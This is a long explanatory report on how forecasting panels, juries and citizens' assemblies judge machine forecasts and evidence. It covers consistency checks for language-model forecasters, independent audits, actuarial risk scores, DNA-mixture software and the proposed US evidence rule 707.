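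A large conflict is therefore a good reason to doubt a forecast, but it does not show which figure to use instead. The calculated answer was closer to the truth in 64% of such cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and in only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

A panel that collects forecasts from several systems should also add up the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) did this for three possible results of the 2026 New York governor's election, using probabilities from three different models, and got a total of 134%.

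### Why passing does not prove accuracy

The event-and-opposite test detects contradictions, but a forecaster can pass it and still be wrong. Someone who answers 50% to every question will always pass. So will a retired engineer who says 20% for a flood and 80% for no flood every time the river runs high, however often it floods.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared ten checks with the accuracy of a range of language models. The event-and-opposite check did not reliably indicate accuracy. Models that failed it more badly tended to have worse Brier scores on questions from forecasting platforms (a correlation of 0.60) but tended, less strongly, to have better scores on questions drawn from news articles (−0.36).

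A check on conditional forecasts was much more informative, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. It requires that

chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both

If there is a 40% chance that the reservoir will release water, and a 90% chance of a flood if it does, the chance of both is 36%. A panel can check this by asking for all three probabilities and multiplying the first two. However, the high correlations come from a small number of models and may partly reflect that better models do better at everything.

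Making forecasts consistent does not make them accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions, its forecasts did not reliably improve. Developers can also train a model to be consistent, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several projects that have done so. If the vendor has trained its system on a particular check, a pass proves little, so the panel should write its own questions.

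A system can fail a consistency check and still be useful. The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human. Yet when Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored the board in ways that make no difference to the game, the program's estimate of a player's winning chances changed by as much as 69% in the examples they show. Such large changes were rare. If a system with a good track record gives contradictory forecasts about Saturday's flood, the panel has more reason to doubt those forecasts than to abandon the system.

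### Letting someone else inspect it

The panel cannot verify the county's note by asking more questions. It does not know whether the system ran only five times, or whether its readings stopped at 11 a.m. Someone has to check the logs, and the panel can rely on an inspector to do it. This audit by proxy resembles the work of the certifiers that Schmidt and Blatt recommend. In criminal cases, defendants have asked courts to give their own experts similar access to source code.

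Murphy tested the AI system on past questions, with four safeguards to keep out information from after the forecast date. A second AI model then checked the search results and still found later information in 1.5% of them. A buyer who saw only the finished forecasts could not have known this. Murphy designed both the system and the audit, so a town would want someone else to repeat the check.

The 2019 citizens' juries relied on others to audit their briefing materials. Jurors could not easily tell whether the scenarios and witnesses favoured accuracy or explanation, so three people with knowledge of the subject and no stake in the result reviewed everything for bias. However, the organisation that ran the juries also recruited the reviewers, and their review did not prevent a difference between the medical and non-medical witnesses that van der Veer and colleagues later listed as a limitation.

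Someone else's inspection can replace the panel's own only if the inspector sees what the panel would have wanted to see, including the complete logs rather than the company's selection. The inspector also has to test the version the county uses on the kind of question the panel will ask.

An independent inspector should hold no shares in the company, and the company should not be able to choose the inspector, withhold payment after a bad report or edit the findings. The county also has an interest if it has already bought the system and a failure would embarrass it. It could reduce this problem by letting a group of councils appoint the inspector and pay a fixed fee in advance. If the inspector uses an AI model to check the system, that model should come from a different developer, because closely related models may overlook the same errors.

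Even a perfect inspection would show only that the company ran the system as it said. A panel needs the track record to check whether events forecast at 80% happen about 80% of the time. When it meets, the panel also needs a short note from the inspector giving the version of the system inspected, the date of the inspection, who paid for it, and anything the company refused to show.

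## How do juries treat algorithms and statistical forecasts?

Juries seem to give statistical forecasts of violence less weight than a clinician's opinion, although the statistics are usually more accurate. Some American juries have to weigh such forecasts to reach a decision. A Texas jury can impose a death sentence only if it finds "a probability" that the defendant will commit more violence and remain a threat to society. It must be sure of this beyond a reasonable doubt, but the law doesn't say how high the probability has to be. About 20 states also have civil commitment laws, which let them detain sex offenders after their prison sentences end if they are likely to reoffend, and in many of those states a jury can make the decision.

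### A psychiatrist's opinion or a score

In 1983, the US Supreme Court considered the case of Thomas Barefoot, whom a Texas jury had sentenced to death for killing a police officer. A psychiatrist who had never examined Barefoot told the jury that the chance of future violence was "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong at least two times in three. A forecaster who always says 100% and is right a third of the time has a Brier score of 0.67, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, since lower is better. The Supreme Court allowed the testimony, trusting cross-examination and opposing experts to help juries tell good forecasts from bad ones.

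In 2001, Daniel Krauss and Bruce Sales compared how two kinds of expert testimony influenced mock jurors in a capital sentencing case. Some jurors heard an expert give a clinical opinion of how dangerous the defendant was. Others heard an expert use an actuarial instrument, which adds up points for facts such as age and previous convictions and shows how often past offenders with a similar total were violent. The clinical opinion influenced the jurors more, even after cross-examination and after an opposing expert testified.

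The preference may depend on how jurors approach the task. In a 2007 experiment on civil commitment, Joel Lieberman and colleagues encouraged some mock jurors to think analytically and others to go by their feelings. The analytical group gave more weight to actuarial testimony, and the other group gave more weight to clinical testimony. A judge could encourage analytical thinking, though a real trial for a sexual crime provokes much stronger feelings than a written case does.

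Wording can also change how jurors respond to a score. Nicholas Scurich and Richard John found in 2011 that people generally favoured committing someone described as having a 26% probability of violence, but generally favoured releasing the same person when described as having a 74% probability of no violence. A lawyer may therefore influence the verdict by choosing the wording, without disputing the score.

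Real jurors have shown little sign of following risk scores. In 2013, Marcus Boccaccini, Darrel Turner, Daniel Murrie and colleagues reported on a survey of people who had just served on commitment juries in Texas. Offenders' risk scores had little connection with how dangerous the jurors thought the offenders were. In a 2015 follow-up, jurors said the scores mattered to them, but less than other things, such as the offender's history. These surveys cannot show what would have happened without the scores. Texas juries in those years also committed nearly everyone who came to trial, so there was little variation in verdicts for the scores to explain.

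### Were the jurors wrong to discount the scores?

On accuracy alone, juries probably should give actuarial forecasts of sexual reoffending more weight than clinicians' unstructured judgments. In 2009, Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon pooled 118 studies of forecasts about sex offenders. Both kinds of forecast rated people who went on to reoffend as higher risk, on average, than people who did not. The difference was 0.67 of a standard deviation for actuarial instruments designed to predict sexual reoffending and 0.42 for clinicians' unstructured judgments.

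The score a juror sees has been worked out for one side of a trial. In 2013, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues published an experiment in which they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files, telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores. The difference was larger on a psychopathy checklist, which requires the scorer's judgment, than on an instrument that mostly counts facts about the offender's past. Jurors therefore have good reason to suspect the psychopathy score, but the remedy is to ask for a second, independent scoring of the file, since relying on a clinician hired by the same side doesn't solve the problem.

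Jurors' own forecasts may be worse than either. In 2013, Thomas Reidy and colleagues examined the prison records of 115 men convicted of aggravated murder in Oregon, on average about 15 years after conviction. Roughly one man in ten had been violent in prison, whether or not the jury had predicted it. The juries' predictions of violence were therefore wrong about 90% of the time and did not distinguish the men who became violent from those who did not. Tighter security on death row could have prevented some of the violence that juries expected. Even so, these results do not support a jury setting aside a tested instrument in favour of its own impression of the defendant.

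### When the machine gives evidence about the past

Most machine evidence in criminal trials concerns something that has already happened, such as whether a particular gun fired a bullet. Researchers can test a bullet-matching system on bullets from known guns, without waiting years for an outcome. However, the output of such systems is often narrower in scope than a forecast. A match score describes only how alike two bullets are, so the jury still has to decide who fired the gun.

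Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, tested how people respond to a bullet-matching algorithm. The algorithm extracts surface profiles from 3D scans of the marks a gun barrel leaves on each bullet. It then compares the profiles and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1, where a high score suggests that the bullets came from the same gun.

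The researchers gave 569 American adults written testimony about an attempted robbery. The only evidence against the defendant, Richard Cole, was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun found in his car. Everyone read a firearms examiner's conclusion. About half also read that the algorithm's result agreed with it, along with testimony from someone who had helped develop the algorithm.

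| Examiner's conclusion | Algorithm's score, for those who saw it | Share of all participants who would convict |
|---|---|---|
| Different guns | 0.034 | 5% |
| Inconclusive | 0.34 | 7% |
| Same gun | 0.989 | 62% |

The examiner's conclusion made a large difference, but the algorithm made no discernible difference to how reliable, credible or scientific people found the evidence. It also barely changed how likely they thought Cole was to be guilty. Rogers and Vanderplas had worried that people would mistake the match score for a probability of guilt, but found no sign of it. Many participants also saw that a match to the gun did not establish who had used it. Participants who read that the bullets matched but would not convict put the chance that the gun was involved at 76% on average, and the chance that Cole committed the crime at 60%.

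This is weak evidence that juries ignore algorithms. The algorithm always agreed with the examiner, so a participant who trusted it completely and one who ignored it would often have given the same answer. Ratings also had little room to rise, because 89% of participants put the examiner's comparison in the top two of seven reliability categories. A better test would have the algorithm contradict the examiner. The participants also decided alone from a transcript, whereas real jurors deliberate together.

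People were less sure that they understood the algorithm. Of those who read about both methods, 25% said they understood everything about the algorithm, compared with 38% for the examiner's comparison. Nobody tested how well they actually understood either method.

### What jurors make of a match statistic

Fingerprint and DNA software often reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the defendant left the trace, divided by its probability if someone else did. The rule for using one is

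odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is combined with the other evidence by multiplying the odds by the ratio. Unlike the rule for combining two forecasts, this needs no division by the base rate, because a likelihood ratio doesn't contain one. Suppose the other evidence gives odds of 1 to 100 that the defendant left a fingerprint. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability to about 9%, while a ratio of 100,000 raises it to 99.9%. Rogers and Vanderplas recount a study in which Brandon Garrett and colleagues gave mock jurors fingerprint ratios ranging from 10 to 100,000. The jurors' estimates of how likely the defendant was to be the source did not differ significantly, apparently because they noticed that there was a match but paid little attention to the number.

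The format of a statistic also affects how people interpret it. Jonathan Koehler told people what proportion of the population would share a DNA profile and asked how many matching people there would be among 500,000. When he gave the proportion as a frequency, 60.7% answered correctly, compared with 42.1% when he gave it as a probability. People who saw the probability were also more likely to believe that the suspect was the source of the DNA.

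Laboratory errors create a harder problem. Suppose the chance that an unrelated person shares the defendant's DNA profile is one in a billion, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one case in 200. The chance of a false match is then about one in 200, and it would hardly change if the chance of a shared profile were one in a trillion. In 1995, Koehler and colleagues found that mock jurors who received both figures separately gave the error rate too little weight, and that jurors were more cautious when they received one combined figure. A court that admits an impressive match statistic should therefore ask the expert to combine it with the error rate, if anyone has measured that rate on similar work.

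Jurors do not always overvalue statistical evidence. David Kaye, Valerie Hans and colleagues showed a videotaped robbery trial to 480 people from an American jury pool. The prosecution's expert testified that mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers and share with their maternal relatives, excluded 99.98% of the population. Some jurors misread the statistics, but their errors favoured the defence more often than the prosecution. Most jurors understood the evidence moderately well, and those with more education in science and mathematics understood it better.

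In a town with 50,000 possible culprits, about ten people, or 0.02%, would match the DNA by chance. One error is to ignore those ten people and conclude that the defendant is 99.98% likely to be guilty. The other is to dismiss the DNA because ten other people would match, even though it rules out nearly everyone else. If the other evidence put the odds of guilt at 1 to 100, the DNA would multiply them by 5,000, to 50 to 1, or about 98%.

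English judges have refused to let juries do this arithmetic. In *R v Adams*, a rape case from the 1990s, the prosecution relied on a DNA match, but the victim did not pick out the defendant at an identity parade. A statistician called by the defence showed the jury how to put a number on each piece of evidence and multiply the numbers together. The Court of Appeal disapproved, saying jurors should weigh evidence with their common sense. The judges had a point, since the jury had no measured figure for most of the evidence and might have argued about invented ones. But common sense leads people to treat ratios of 10 and 100,000 alike. An expert could instead show jurors what the match would mean for several starting odds and let them choose which odds to start from.

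### How courts check evidence that jurors cannot

Since jurors can't audit an expert's method, American courts have judges screen it first. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether a method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use and whether scientists generally accept it. Some states, including New York, rely mainly on general acceptance. The judge decides only whether the jury may hear the evidence, so a jury that treats admission as proof of accuracy will give weak evidence too much weight.

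At trial, the other side can cross-examine the expert and call one of its own. In 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera tested the effect of an opposing expert by giving mock jurors a transcript in which a defence expert relied on either a well-designed or a badly designed study. Hearing an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when that expert explained what was wrong with the study's method. It did not help them tell the good study from the bad one. As in Krauss and Sales's study, the adversarial process changed how jurors voted without making them much better judges of the science.

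Cross-examination is even harder when a machine did the analysis. A lawyer can question the analyst who ran the software or the person who wrote it, but the analyst may not know why the software produced its result, so defendants have asked to see the code. The longest dispute has been over software that interprets mixed DNA.

### The fight over DNA-mixture software

A stain on a gun may contain DNA from two or more people. Each person has two genetic variants, one from each parent, at every location the laboratory examines. The software works out which combinations of people could have produced the mixture.

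Suppose a stain from two people shows four variants at one DNA location, A, B, C and D, each of which makes up 10% of the variants in the population. The suspect has A and B. If the suspect contributed, the other person must have C and D, and the probability of that is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02. If two unknown people contributed, the probability that they have all four variants between them is 24 × 0.1⁴, or 0.0024, because there are 24 ways to distribute the variants. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.0024, or about 8. Ten independent locations like this one would give a ratio of about 1.6 billion.

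Real DNA stains can be hard to interpret because some genetic variants fail to appear, the testing process creates false ones, and nobody may know how many people contributed. The software has to assign probabilities to these possibilities, and different programs do so differently. In one New York murder case, the program TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result on a sample that another program, STRmix, linked to the defendant, Nick Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own work, and Hillary was acquitted in 2016.

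TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, has resisted releasing the source code, which is a trade secret. Perlin argues that the program should be tested by running it on DNA mixtures whose contributors are known and counting its errors. The company estimates that one person would need more than eight years to read the roughly 170,000 lines of code, and doing so still wouldn't show how often the program is right. A Pennsylvania appeal court accepted in 2012 that scientists could validate the program without the code. New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele in *People v. Wakefield* (2022) and rejected the claim that the defendant had a right to confront the source code as a witness. But a New Jersey appeal court ruled in *State v. Pickett* (2021) that the defence should have access to the code, under an order protecting its secrecy, before the trial judge decided whether the program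 was reliable.

The strongest argument for giving defendants access comes from New York City's own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). The city's medical examiner used FST in more than 1,300 criminal cases and for years refused to let defence experts read its code. In 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the office to let them see it. Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert, found an undisclosed function that under certain conditions left a DNA location's data out of the calculation.

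Leaving out a location can greatly change the result. If nine locations each multiply the odds against a suspect by 10, and a tenth divides them by 1,000, the overall ratio is one million, but it rises to one billion if the tenth is left out. In 2019, Jeanna Matthews and colleagues measured the function's effect on the 439 samples from the laboratory's own validation study. It was triggered in 104 of them, and skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample.

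This case only partly refutes Perlin's argument. Matthews and colleagues measured the harm by running the program on known samples, the kind of test Perlin recommends, and the laboratory could have found it by repeating its validation after changing the program. But the researchers knew what to look for because someone had read the code. Validation can show how often a program errs on the tested mixtures, and code review can reveal a function that no test was designed to catch. A laboratory that has measured low error rates on similar mixtures, using the current version, has a good case for its evidence even if the code is secret, and a stronger one if the defence can also run its own samples.

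It is crucial that the tested mixtures resemble the one in the case. In 2016, a council of scientists advising President Obama concluded that the published studies supported using these programs on mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest had contributed at least 20% of the DNA. A record on such mixtures doesn't show that a program can pick out someone who contributed 2% of the DNA in a five-person stain.

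### A proposed rule for machine evidence

US Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side that calls an expert to show that the expert's methods are reliable. But the rule does not clearly apply when machine output reaches the jury without an expert. For example, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, describes a witness who presents a facial-recognition result but only pressed the button and does not know how the system works.

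The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standards as expert testimony. In June 2025, its parent committee voted to publish a draft for comment, with only the Justice Department voting against, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The draft was published in August. It drew more than 70 written comments and two days of hearings, according to the advisory committee's May 2026 agenda.

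Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that AI output was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Opponents thought the rule premature or unnecessary. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the Justice Department's view that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative needs. The supporters have the better argument that Rule 702 leaves a gap, because it governs expert witnesses and is an uncertain protection when no expert testifies. It is harder to establish how often anyone exploits that gap.

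Most commenters disliked the draft's phrase "machine-generated evidence". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, objected that the phrase would literally cover a computer printout. Much as in the dispute over DNA software, some commenters thought an expert should always have to vouch for AI output, while others argued that unbiased validation tests could be enough.

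At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee rewrote the draft to cover only "artificial intelligence", which it defined broadly enough to include systems that make predictions. The new version would require the side offering the evidence to:

- show that it will help the jury and rests on sufficient data;
- show that the methods are reliable and that the system applied them reliably to the case;
- ordinarily call an expert to explain this to the judge, although other proof could be enough in exceptional circumstances;
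- give the other side fair notice.

Under the notes to the draft, judges would ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. But an expert could overcome this by describing the system's training and producing validation studies that show a low error rate.

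The notes also say that the expert might testify only to the judge, so the jury could hear the output without hearing the expert. They therefore suggest that judges consider warning jurors that machine evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. A judge could make this warning more useful by adding the system's measured error rate and the test conditions.

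The committee did not send the new version out for comment. It reported this to its parent committee for a June meeting and planned to consult technical and legal experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule, in any form, was more than three years from taking effect. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the committee met in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes, which a separate draft rule covers. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules project.

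The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes another way to close the gap. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, which no rule directly forbids. Witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, and courts could then use the existing exceptions to decide which statements to admit. The committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which nobody can do with an AI system. Bellin's proposal would keep out the officer's testimony, but a court admitting a machine's output under an exception would still need some evidence of how often the machine is right.

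Neither proposal would help juries much when they weigh forecasts of violence. The federal rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, and most civil commitment trials take place in state courts, where the expert who usually presents the risk scores is already subject to the state's own rules.

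## How do citizens' assemblies use expert models?

Citizens' assemblies mostly take an expert model as given. Members question the experts who present it and then vote, often on options those experts helped to prepare, but they can rarely change the model's assumptions to see how the results differ. Unlike trial jurors, they can sometimes call for another witness, but they have no judge to screen the evidence and no opposing lawyer to hire a rival expert, so they depend heavily on the organisers to choose sound evidence and a fair range of experts.

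### Who chooses the evidence

An assembly usually has 20 to 200 members, who meet for at least five or six days over three to six months, according to DemNext's *Impact Report 2025* (2025). Several groups may shape the evidence before members hear it. Six committees of the House of Commons set up Climate Assembly UK to ask how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, and its 108 members met over six weekends in 2020. According to the assembly's report, *The path to net zero*, four experts drafted the programme, wrote a brief for each speaker and suggested names. An advisory panel of 19 people, from organisations as different as Greenpeace and the free-market Adam Smith Institute, then commented on the plans and the written briefings, but Parliament had the final say.

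The members heard 47 speakers. The organisers told them which speakers were there to cover the range of views and which to argue for their own.

An advisory panel like this can notice a missing option, a lopsided list of speakers or a slanted briefing. Checking a model's figures is a different job, closer to that of Schmidt and Blatt's certifiers, and even a panel that represents every view can miss an error that all sides share. After the last weekend, 95% of assembly members agreed that they had understood almost everything the speakers presented, and 78% agreed that the information was fair and balanced. These are members' own impressions, so they don't show that members understood the evidence or that it was accurate.

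*Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) ranks five ways of choosing witnesses. The lowest-ranked is for the body that commissioned the assembly to recommend them, and the highest-ranked is for the participants to name them. But people new to a subject may not know whom they need to hear, and may choose witnesses who already agree with them. Members facing a machine forecast might never think to call the person who scored the system's earlier forecasts. Organisers chose at least the first witnesses in all ten projects the paper covers. In one, a set of Australian juries on nuclear power, members could pick later witnesses from a list.

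### What the Scottish juries found hard

Roberts and colleagues looked most closely at three Scottish citizens' juries on onshore wind farms, which met in the winter of 2013–14 and had 47 members in total. Each jury met on two Saturdays. On the first, it heard background from a neutral witness, then heard from two witnesses who favoured wind farms and two who opposed them. Each witness spoke for 10 to 15 minutes. There were three sessions, each ending with about 20 minutes of questions, so each jury had about an hour for questions, or three to four minutes per juror. Jurors could email further questions before the second Saturday, when they deliberated without the witnesses. Two organisers were available to look things up in a handbook and the witnesses' presentations.

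The organisers had to approach 25 people to find seven witnesses, all of them men. One of the seven sat on the board that had drawn up the list of candidates.

The project's evaluators thought some presentations were too complex, and several jurors wanted more time. Nobody had given the jurors any practice in picking evidence apart before they heard it. They also doubted that the neutral witness was neutral. Even so, most of their questions were about facts, and Roberts and colleagues conclude that they learned a great deal and challenged what they heard. (Roberts also co-wrote the project's own report, so this is not an outsider's verdict.)

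Four of the seven witnesses doubted how much the jurors could learn, and one complained of having to "dumb down" the material. Each witness thought his own evidence was sound but the other witnesses' was not. None sent in his slides beforehand, although the organisers had asked for them. Afterwards, 97% of the jurors said they would take part in something similar again, while most of the witnesses said they probably would not.

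A lay body that wants to question the people behind a model may therefore struggle to get them to attend, even when the model is not secret. The Scottish juries were a research project with no power over any wind farm, which probably made it harder to recruit experts.

### Live experts in Ireland, fixed figures in the Netherlands

An Irish assembly in 2017 and a Dutch online exercise in 2021 asked citizens about national climate policy, but gave them expert evidence in very different ways.

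| | Irish assembly | Dutch online exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 99 citizens and a chair | 10,810 people |
| Time | Two weekends | Usually 20 to 30 minutes |
| Question | How can the state make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change? | How should the country cut emissions to 55% below the 1990 level by 2030? |
| Options on offer | About 60, from expert witnesses | 10, from researchers and policymakers |
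| Contact with experts | Talks, then questions | None |
| Result | 13 recommendations, each with at least 80% support | Majority support for 7 of the 10 options |

The Irish members could challenge any claim in person and put forward ideas of their own, but they seldom did. Somebody suggested growing seaweed as an alternative to animal protein, but most questions were requests for clarification. One member later recalled that the assembly kept asking the experts what to recommend because its members felt like complete novices. The experts spoke from a platform and the chair introduced them by their senior positions, which may have encouraged members to defer to them.

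All 13 recommendations matched proposals that the experts had made. Here too, agreement is weak evidence of reliance, because a list of 60 proposals will include most of the sensible ideas that citizens might have had anyway. Proposals did better when several experts made them or one expert pushed them hard, which is stronger evidence, though experts may also push hardest for the best ideas. Agreeing with the experts did not make the assembly timid. It recommended a tax on farm emissions, which the prime minister rejected as soon as the report came out.

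In the Dutch exercise, each participant moved sliders to show how much extra effort the government should put into measures such as a meat tax or offshore wind. A running total showed how close the package came to the 55% target. Participants could also click on a measure to see its estimated costs and other effects.

Participants could not change the researchers' estimates, so someone who thought road pricing would keep fewer drivers at home than the researchers assumed could not enter a lower figure. The website presented the effects as facts, with links to official reports, so participants might not have realised there was anything to dispute. They could write in their own proposals, and some suggested giving nature legal rights, but the researchers left these out of their main conclusions. In a sample of 2,000 responses, the most common complaint, made by 148 people, was that there were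 too few options.

To test a model properly, a lay body would need to be able to question an expert and see new results. Irish members could tell an expert that they doubted a figure but would not see a new result, while Dutch participants, who had no expert to question, saw a new total every time they moved a slider.

### Scenarios at Climate Assembly UK

Assemblies often write their recommendations from scratch. Climate Assembly UK did this for some topics, but for others it asked members to vote on scenarios and options that the experts had prepared. This saved time and made members face the main trade-offs. It also dealt with the risk that members' favourite measures on travel, heating and food, chosen separately, would together miss net zero, since somebody has to work out which packages would reach it.

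The members had some say over the options. The experts drew on members' comments from earlier weekends, and members occasionally modified an option before voting on it. But changing an option does not change the assumptions behind it. Suppose members believe that households will replace their gas boilers more slowly than a scenario assumes. They can vote against the scenario, but only a new run of the model would show how much more the country would then have to do elsewhere. Climate Assembly UK describes changes to the options, but no new model runs during the assembly.

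The target was also fixed, because it was already law. *Treatment of uncertainty in determining the UK's path to Net Zero* recounts that the Committee on Climate Change, the government's official adviser, had recommended it in 2019. The committee's chief executive, Chris Stark, was one of the four experts who planned the assembly. He said afterwards, in Climate Assembly UK's *UK path to net zero must be underpinned by education, choice, fairness*, that members' views would "help inform the scenarios" the committee was developing. The committee's five pathways to net zero, published at the end of 2020, included its own judgements about what was uncertain. The assembly had finished by then, so the citizens who had influenced the scenarios could not question them as a body.

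Votes are also hard to use as inputs to a model. World Nuclear News' *UK Citizens' Assembly demands action on climate change* reports that 46% of members opposed nuclear power as part of the route to net zero and 35% supported it. Their main worries were cost, safety and waste. A modeller cannot tell from the vote how many of the 46% disbelieved the cost estimates and how many accepted them but opposed nuclear power anyway. A better forecast might have changed the minds of those who disbelieved the estimates.

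*Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), from CAST, a UK centre for research on climate and society, criticises assemblies for treating climate change as a technical problem and their members as "empty vessels to be filled with knowledge". This criticism fits the Irish weekends better than the British ones. When Stephen Elstub and colleagues evaluated Climate Assembly UK, they found that members hardly discussed the experts' information in their small groups. The members may have been thinking independently, or much of the evidence may have made little impression on them.

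### Turning a discussion into numbers

Citizens can supply a model's assumptions instead of receiving its results. The Energy Demand Research Centre (EDRC), a British research group, set up a citizens' panel to do this. EDRC's *More art than science* (2025) describes the panel's first topic, food. Members heard from experts in two online sessions, then spent a day together working out what a more sustainable national diet would look like.

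The modellers needed numbers, but a question such as "What percentage of people in the UK should be vegetarian by 2050?" would have produced guesses, so they gave the members flashcards. Each card showed a level of ambition for one part of the food system, such as where food comes from, and members chose the cards closest to the future they wanted. The modellers turned these choices and what people had said into assumptions about how far and how fast diets would change. They ran the model and showed the panel the results at a later session.

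EDRC found that more restricted choices gave the model more usable inputs, while freer discussion revealed more about what people thought. A group might pick a card for "much less meat" after agreeing that school meals should change first and that hill farmers should carry on as they are. The modeller then has to enter a figure, perhaps a 40% fall in meat-eating by 2050, which may leave out both conditions. Another modeller might hear the same discussion and enter 30%. The group therefore needs to see the figure entered as well as the model's result, or it cannot tell whether the model represents its views.

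The members asked whether models were biased towards the outlook of academic "elites". Some objected when a speaker gave the global average for emissions from beef instead of the British figure. They didn't need to understand the model to make this objection, and it was a good one, because an average from the wrong population misleads people.

Their choice of which witnesses to trust is harder to defend. Many found a dairy farmer more believable than the academics and officials, and some wanted to hear from influencers. A farmer can explain very well what it would take to change a dairy farm, but has no special knowledge of the country's methane emissions and has a stake in the answer.

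### Choosing without an agreed forecast

Sometimes the experts cannot agree on the figures either. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which people do not know or cannot agree on how the main forces in a system are related, how probable different values of the key quantities are, or how to value the outcomes. In such cases, analysts run a model many times under different assumptions and look for a choice that performs reasonably well across them, instead of starting from a best forecast.

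Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a flood wall. A model gives the total cost of building and flood damage over 30 years, in millions of pounds, under three assumptions about future floods:

| | Few floods | More floods | Many floods | Most it could cost above the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 1 | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| Low wall | 4 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| High wall | 9 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

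Each choice is cheapest in one column. Analysts often use "regret" to mean how much more a choice costs than the cheapest one in the same column. The low wall's regret is never above £3 million, while the others' can reach £8 million or £10 million, so the low wall is the robust choice.

The town can also ask how wrong a forecast would have to be to change the decision. If we leave out the middle column for simplicity, the low wall is cheapest on average when the chance of many floods is between about 27% and 71%. The town can therefore choose the low wall even if one expert puts that chance at 35% and another puts it at 65%.

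However, the answer depends on which futures are included. Suppose a resident points out that developers will build houses behind any wall. The analysts add a future in which an extreme flood comes over the low wall and into those houses. In that future, the total cost is £45 million with the low wall, £40 million with no wall and £12 million with the high wall. The low wall's regret rises to £33 million, and the high wall becomes the robust choice. Lay people can contribute in this way without being able to audit the model, provided they speak up before the analysts finish.

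RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* argues that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust, and that experts and the public should work out robust solutions together. This is convincing for a wall that has to last for decades, but much less so for the flood panel's decision about Saturday. The county has a record of how often floods follow the system's forecasts, and treating every future as equally possible would ignore that record.

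In *The Odyssean Process* (2023), the Odyssean Institute, a British group concerned with catastrophic risks, proposes combining these methods with a citizens' assembly. Experts would first identify the main trends and uncertainties. About 100 citizens would then set out their values, possible solutions and doubts, and use the modelling to develop plans that meet several criteria. When the institute presented the idea online, one reader objected that citizens in an ordinary assembly can check each other's reasoning but can't check a sophisticated statistical model, so whoever controlled the model could quietly control the result. The reader suggested letting the citizens oversee the modelling or hiring several competing teams. The institute replied that citizens would deliberate on their own before seeing the experts' findings, and would learn about the models' limits.

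Deliberating before hearing from the experts protects the citizens' values from the experts' framing, but it doesn't help them spot a bad model. Having competing teams build models would help more with that, as long as the teams did not all start from the same data.

### Is it better to work a forecast out together?

Harford argues that making a forecast is often valuable in itself, as well as for the number it produces. A council that only receives a forecast misses the thinking that goes into making one, much as someone who has an AI system write an essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting it. As evidence, he cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

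That finding supports only part of his argument. People in a tournament make forecasts that events will prove right or wrong, and this may be what makes them more open-minded. Members of an assembly discussing 2050 get no such correction. Studies of citizens' juries and assemblies also differ on how much discussion matters. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found in 2003 that information changed people's opinions more than discussion did, while Eoin O'Malley, David Farrell and Jane Suiter found the reverse in 2020. Neither result shows whether the new opinions were better.

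A shared process does not guarantee a more accurate forecast either. The professional forecasters in the Metaculus contest could discuss every question, and the best bots still came very close to matching them. A council that replaced a good machine forecast with its own might predict the river less accurately, even if it understood the river better.

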